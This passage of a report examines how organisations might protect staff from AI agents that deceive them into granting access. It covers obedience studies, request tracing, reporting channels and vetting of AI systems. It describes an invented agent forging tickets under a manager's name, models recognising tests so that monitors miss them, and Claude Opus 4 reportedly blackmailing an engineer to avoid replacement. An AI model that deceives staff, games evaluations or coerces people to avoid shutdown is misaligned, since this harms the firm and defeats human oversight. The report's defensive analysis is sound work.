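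The draft was an unfinished exercise by a small team over 12 weeks, so it is weak evidence of how often real safety cases have the same gap. But the team included people with experience in safety engineering, and they noticed the problem only when they consulted guidance from another field. Guidance in that field is also incomplete, since CISA's revised guide omits the risks from AI systems themselves. A firm's AI safety review and its insider-threat programme could therefore both fail to cover an AI that deceives the firm's own administrator.

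## Could the checks be changed so that they catch deceived staff?

Most existing checks look for bad motives or unusual acts, and a deceived employee may show neither. An organisation could try to hire people who are hard to deceive, trace each sensitive act back to whoever asked for it, make it safe for staff to report odd requests, or vet the AI systems that might deceive them.

### Hiring people who are hard to deceive

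If some people reliably question false instructions, background investigators could try to identify those people. Whether this would work depends on how much a person's response comes from character rather than the situation.

Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes a well-known test of obedience at work. A member of Charles Hofling's research team phoned 22 nurses on night duty, calling himself Dr Smith. None of them had met him. He told each nurse to give a patient 20 mg of a drug and said he would sign the form when he arrived in about ten minutes. The pills were harmless, but the label gave a maximum of 10 mg a day. The drug was also not on the ward's stock list, and hospital rules did not allow nurses to give medication on a phoned order. Even so, 21 of the 22 nurses began to comply before a hidden observer stopped them. Only one nurse asked who Dr Smith was.

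The order resembles the request in the unusual case, because it seemed to come from someone with authority but gave the nurse several reasons to hesitate. About half of the 21 nurses did not notice the overdose. The rest noticed it but assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe. They also said that doctors often phoned in orders and were annoyed when nurses refused, so they may not have seen the breach of the rules as a warning.

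In 1977 Rank and Jacobson repeated the test with 18 nurses but changed three things: the caller used the name of a real doctor the nurses knew, the drug was Valium, which they also knew, and they could consult colleagues. Only 2 of the 18 prepared to give the overdose. JoVE, a publisher of science videos, credits the chance to discuss the order with others. But because all three things changed at once, the nurses' knowledge of the drug could explain the result equally well.

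Both studies were small and are old. In a simulated emergency from 2020, also described by Simply Psychology, 24 of 48 hospital teams followed a senior doctor's incorrect drug order. Compliance with a bad order has ranged from 11% to 95%, depending on the circumstances.

The psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiments support the same conclusion. He told participants to give another person what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 versions of the experiment with 740 participants, of whom 43.6% continued to the maximum voltage. Eight features of the situation affected how many continued, including how legitimate the experimenter seemed and how far he was from the participant. However, the analysis compared versions of the experiment, not individuals, so it doesn't show how much personality matters.

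The evidence on personality is less consistent. *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* cites research suggesting that agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion and neuroticism influence compliance. Conscientiousness includes a tendency to follow rules, which adjudicators want in cleared staff. But *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students* (Violato, Witschen and colleagues, 2021) describes the findings on personality, confidence and speaking up as indeterminate.

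Krackow and Blass (1995), in *When Nurses Obey or Defy Inappropriate Physician Orders*, sent questionnaires to 500 nurses, asking about the last time they had carried out or refused an inappropriate order. The nurses who obeyed differed from those who refused in whom they held responsible for the possible harm, but not significantly in their demographics or in the circumstances of the incident. These results fit neither explanation well, though the nurses were relying on memory and may have adjusted their views on responsibility to fit what they had done.

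The situation seems to explain more than character does. The comparison is not quite fair, because researchers have changed situations dramatically in experiments but have mostly measured personality with questionnaires. Still, according to *Beliefs about Obedience Levels in Studies Conducted within the Milgram Paradigm*, people asked to predict what Milgram's participants would do tend to overestimate the role of character and underestimate the situation.

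Even a test with some predictive power might achieve little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all applicants would act on a certain false instruction. A personality test divides them into two equal groups, and 45% of one group would act on the instruction, compared with 55% of the other. If the agency hired only from the first group, it would turn away half its applicants and reduce successful deceptions by a tenth.

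Asking applicants how they would respond is unlikely to work either. When Hofling's team described the phone call to 33 nurses and student nurses at another hospital, 31 said they would refuse. They were different people and under no pressure, so the gap between their answers and what the other nurses did is only a rough guide to how well people predict their own behaviour. But an interviewer would also have to rely on answers given under no pressure.

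Obedience research also has limited bearing on deception. Hofling's nurses had a label that contradicted the order, and Milgram's participants could tell that they were apparently hurting someone. In the routine case, nothing contradicts the ticket, so the records administrator would have to be someone who checks even ordinary requests to catch the deception. An agency that hired only such people would get slower work every day.

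### Tracing the request

An insider-threat programme usually records who did what. It could also record who asked for it. For the administrator's grants, this might work as follows:

1. Every person and every AI agent has a separate account, and the ticket system records which account created each ticket, whatever name appears on it.
2. The archive system links each grant of access to the ticket or AI conversation that led to it.
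3. Software compares the account that created the ticket with the supposed sender, and holds the grant if they don't match.
4. For sensitive archives, someone also confirms the request with the supposed sender, in person or by phone, before the access opens.

If the AI agent used its own account, the comparison in step 3 would stop the false ticket in all three versions of the case, because that comparison works even when the request is ordinary.

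The comparison fails if the agent can create tickets through the manager's account. According to a sponsored article published by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, AI agents often have the same permissions as the employee using them, and firms that don't give agents separate identities have an "attribution gap". The article comes from a company with services to sell and gives no figures, but the technical point is sound. Without separate agent identities, the log would list the manager as the ticket's creator, and only the phone call could expose the deception.

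An administrator who makes 4 grants a day makes about 1,000 in a year of 250 working days. Confirming each one with a 2-minute call would take about 33 hours of her time over the year, and about as much of her managers' time.

The firm could instead confirm one request in five, chosen at random, which would take about 7 hours. If a call exposes a false ticket nine times out of ten, the firm would have a 0.2 × 0.9, or 18%, chance of catching any one false ticket. Over the six requests in the prolonged case, its chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.82⁶, or about 70%. Random checks can catch false requests that look ordinary as well as those that look odd. The firm could still confirm every request for its most sensitive archives.

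Hospitals have made comparable changes since the 1960s. Simply Psychology mentions electronic orders, pharmacist checks and read-back rules, under which a nurse repeats a phoned order to the caller. Reading an order back catches a misheard dose but not an impostor, because the impostor is the one who confirms it. A pharmacist, however, can object independently. Similarly, a call to the manager helps only if the administrator finds the number somewhere other than in the ticket, because an impostor could have supplied the number there.

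If the AI is an adviser instead of an impostor, someone would have to ask the project team "Which archives do you need?" and compare the answer with the AI's list. If they read out the list and asked whether it was right, a busy team might agree to all of it. Linking the access grant to the saved conversation would also give investigators the AI's advice, which an ordinary audit log leaves out.

A manager who receives many calls may start to say yes without thinking, much as Hofling's nurses had grown used to orders by phone. The manager may also have been deceived, and the firm would then have to trace what prompted the manager's request. Safeguards that work regardless of intent, such as two-person approval, would still help in both cases.

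No published trial seems to have measured how many deceptions are stopped by request tracing. The case for it is based on its design and on earlier deceptions that people exposed by checking the claim itself.

### Making it safe to report odd requests

Blame-free reporting lets an employee question a request, or admit that she acted on one she now doubts, without being punished for an honest mistake. Her report should go to a team that can contact the supposed sender and search for other requests from the same source.

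Research in hospitals suggests why staff stay silent. A synthesis of 11 qualitative studies, covering 504 healthcare workers, found that hierarchy discourages people from speaking up, according to Simply Psychology. *It Is Difficult to Always Be an Antagonist*, a study of Canadian nurses, cites research in which defying the medical hierarchy could put a nurse's career at risk.

Fear of blame can also affect what people do after a mistake. In *A grounded theory of the implementation of medical orders by clinical nurses*, nurses in Iran worried about legal action and loss of standing if they made errors carrying out orders. The ways they protected themselves added to their distress and may have endangered patients.

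Training alone may not solve this. Violato and colleagues say programmes that encourage health workers to speak up have had inconsistent results. In their own experiment, 59 students worked with an actor playing a senior doctor who kept failing to insert a breathing tube. About two weeks earlier, the students had practised speaking up, yet 21 of them did not directly challenge him, according to Simply Psychology. A writing exercise meant to help them speak up made no significant difference.

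Making the challenge less awkward may help more. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) cites an analysis of different versions of Milgram's experiments. On average, about 55% of participants obeyed to the end in versions where stopping meant a direct clash with the experimenter, and about 11% in versions where it did not.

A firm could apply this by putting a "check this request" button on every ticket. The button would pause the grant and send the manager a query through a separate system, so the administrator would not have to confront or accuse anyone. The effect might be smaller than in Milgram's experiments, because his participants had an obvious reason to stop and the administrator may have only a slight doubt. In the routine case she would have no doubt, and so no reason to press the button.

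A firm can't promise cleared staff complete freedom from blame, because it must report adverse information about them to the government. An administrator who realises she has opened an archive to the wrong service might therefore risk her clearance by saying so, even though prompt reporting counts in her favour under the adjudicative guidelines. The government could reduce the problem by stating that an employee who promptly reports a deception will not lose her clearance for having believed it.

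Heavier monitoring could make staff more reluctant to report if they expect the firm to search the logs for other mistakes. It could also make them more willing, since someone who expects to be found out may prefer to speak first. The hospital studies concern rank and blame, not monitoring, so they only indirectly support the worry that monitoring discourages reporting. Martin and Mercer (2025) argue in *I'm Sorry Dave* that high trust benefits an organisation well beyond security, but they do not measure how much monitoring reduces trust. Request tracing adds to the records a firm keeps about its staff, so the firm would be wise to say in advance how it will use those records.

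Reports are also useless if managers ignore them. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) describes staff who took security concerns to the company's leaders and board, in some cases before late 2022. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show that its security programme is working. The warnings were about weak controls, not deceptive requests, but employees who expect no response to one kind of warning may not report the other.

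### Vetting the AI

In the invented case, the AI agent has the hidden purpose that vetting tries to find in people. Pistillo and colleagues point out that most US insider-threat rules apply to "a person" or to "personnel", so they may not cover an AI model with the same access. In their June 2026 memo they recommend three measures as a minimum:

- adversarial tests, in conditions like those of the model's intended job, of whether it would misuse its access
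- continuous monitoring that reports harmful actions and blocks them promptly
- control measures that prevent harm even if a model gets past the tests and the monitoring

They also want the government to specify which behaviours would disqualify a model from access, and how officials would contain such a model and withdraw its permissions.

Martin and Mercer reach a similar position from the study of personnel security. Martin is a former head of the British government's authority on the subject, and Mercer is a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute. They pair the usual measures for people with measures for AI systems, and the table adapts some of these pairs to the invented case.

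| Measure for people | Counterpart for an AI | What it might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on history and character | Tests before use, information about the model's training data, and its reputation | A tendency to deceive staff |
| Checks after granting access | Automated monitoring and new tests after each update | A false ticket, or a change in behaviour |
| Observation by colleagues | Models from other developers that review its output | A ticket that names the wrong sender |
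| Dismissal | Decommissioning | Nothing, but it stops further requests |

In one of their examples, which is close to the administrator's case, an AI might persuade a human systems manager to give it more access by saying it cannot do its work otherwise. They recommend designing AI systems to minimise this kind of gradual, hidden growth in access. A firm could apply the idea by regularly reviewing everything each agent or service can open, whoever granted the access.

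An AI is easier to test than a person. Martin and Mercer suggest that testers with enough resources might be able to evaluate a model in a day, because software can run many tests quickly and without breaks. Testers can also put the model in the relevant situation, where its task requires an archive and it has information about who can open it.

An agent that writes no false tickets in testing may still write some at work. If it writes none in n independent tests, testers can be about 95% confident that its true rate of false tickets in those conditions is below 3/n. After 3,000 clean tests, the limit is 1 in 1,000. At that limit, an agent that writes 50,000 tickets a year at work would write about 50 false ones.

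The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests and at work. Apollo Research, which published the memo, warned separately in May 2026 that a model's awareness of being evaluated can undermine security assessments. It wants evaluators to have deeper access to models' inner workings. Martin and Mercer recommend keeping tests private so that bad actors can't prepare for them, but a model may still work out that a situation is artificial. Agents therefore also need to be monitored at work, although a monitor can miss a deception if the agent's reasons sound legitimate.

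Later evidence has weakened part of Martin and Mercer's argument. They wrote in early 2025 that an AI was unlikely to become hostile solely because its owner was about to decommission it. In later simulations, Claude Opus 4 often tried to blackmail an engineer when it faced replacement. Their broader complaint, that the evidence on insider risk is "flimsy" for both people and AI, is harder to dismiss.

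A firm can vet only the AI systems it uses. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), AI models broke into companies' networks during security tests, partly by impersonating humans. Those companies had not chosen the models and had no opportunity to test them. Against an outside AI, a firm still has to rely on checking the request.

### What AI companies do now

AI companies have strong reasons to protect their employees from manipulation by AI, since those employees work with the most capable models. But recent reporting on the companies' insider-threat problem is mainly about deliberate misconduct. In October 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers said the case showed why AI companies need tighter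 controls on employees' access to sensitive information. *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling confidential information. Neither case provides evidence about deceived employees, because the alleged conduct was deliberate.

OpenAI's known measures mostly restrict access. AsiaOne reports that in August 2026 a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to work on security infrastructure, and that the company has restricted access to sensitive work. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* describes fingerprint scans for some office areas, computers that never connect to the internet, and a rule that blocks connections to outside networks unless someone approves them. Some staff found the earlier restrictions almost impossible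 to work with, and one person told the Financial Times that "you either had everything or nothing."

Such measures also limit the harm a deceived employee can do, because nobody can trick her into opening something she can't open. They help less with an administrator whose job is to give other people and programs access. If she can approve exceptions to a restriction, someone can trick her into approving one.

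According to a court filing cited by AsiaOne, the engineer in the criminal case used an AI tool meant for employees to look for internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. If investigators learned this from the tool's records, similar records could help trace requests by showing what an AI told an employee before she granted access.

General advice has begun to cover AI agents. SecurityInfoWatch's *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem* recommends treating them as insiders by limiting their access, monitoring their actions and keeping people in charge of them. CISA's revised guide still does not cover deception by an organisation's own AI. An employee who suspects that her firm's AI assistant has misled her needs to know whom to tell, and that person needs the authority to suspend the assistant and search its other conversations. None of these accounts of company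 practice or guidance describes such a procedure.
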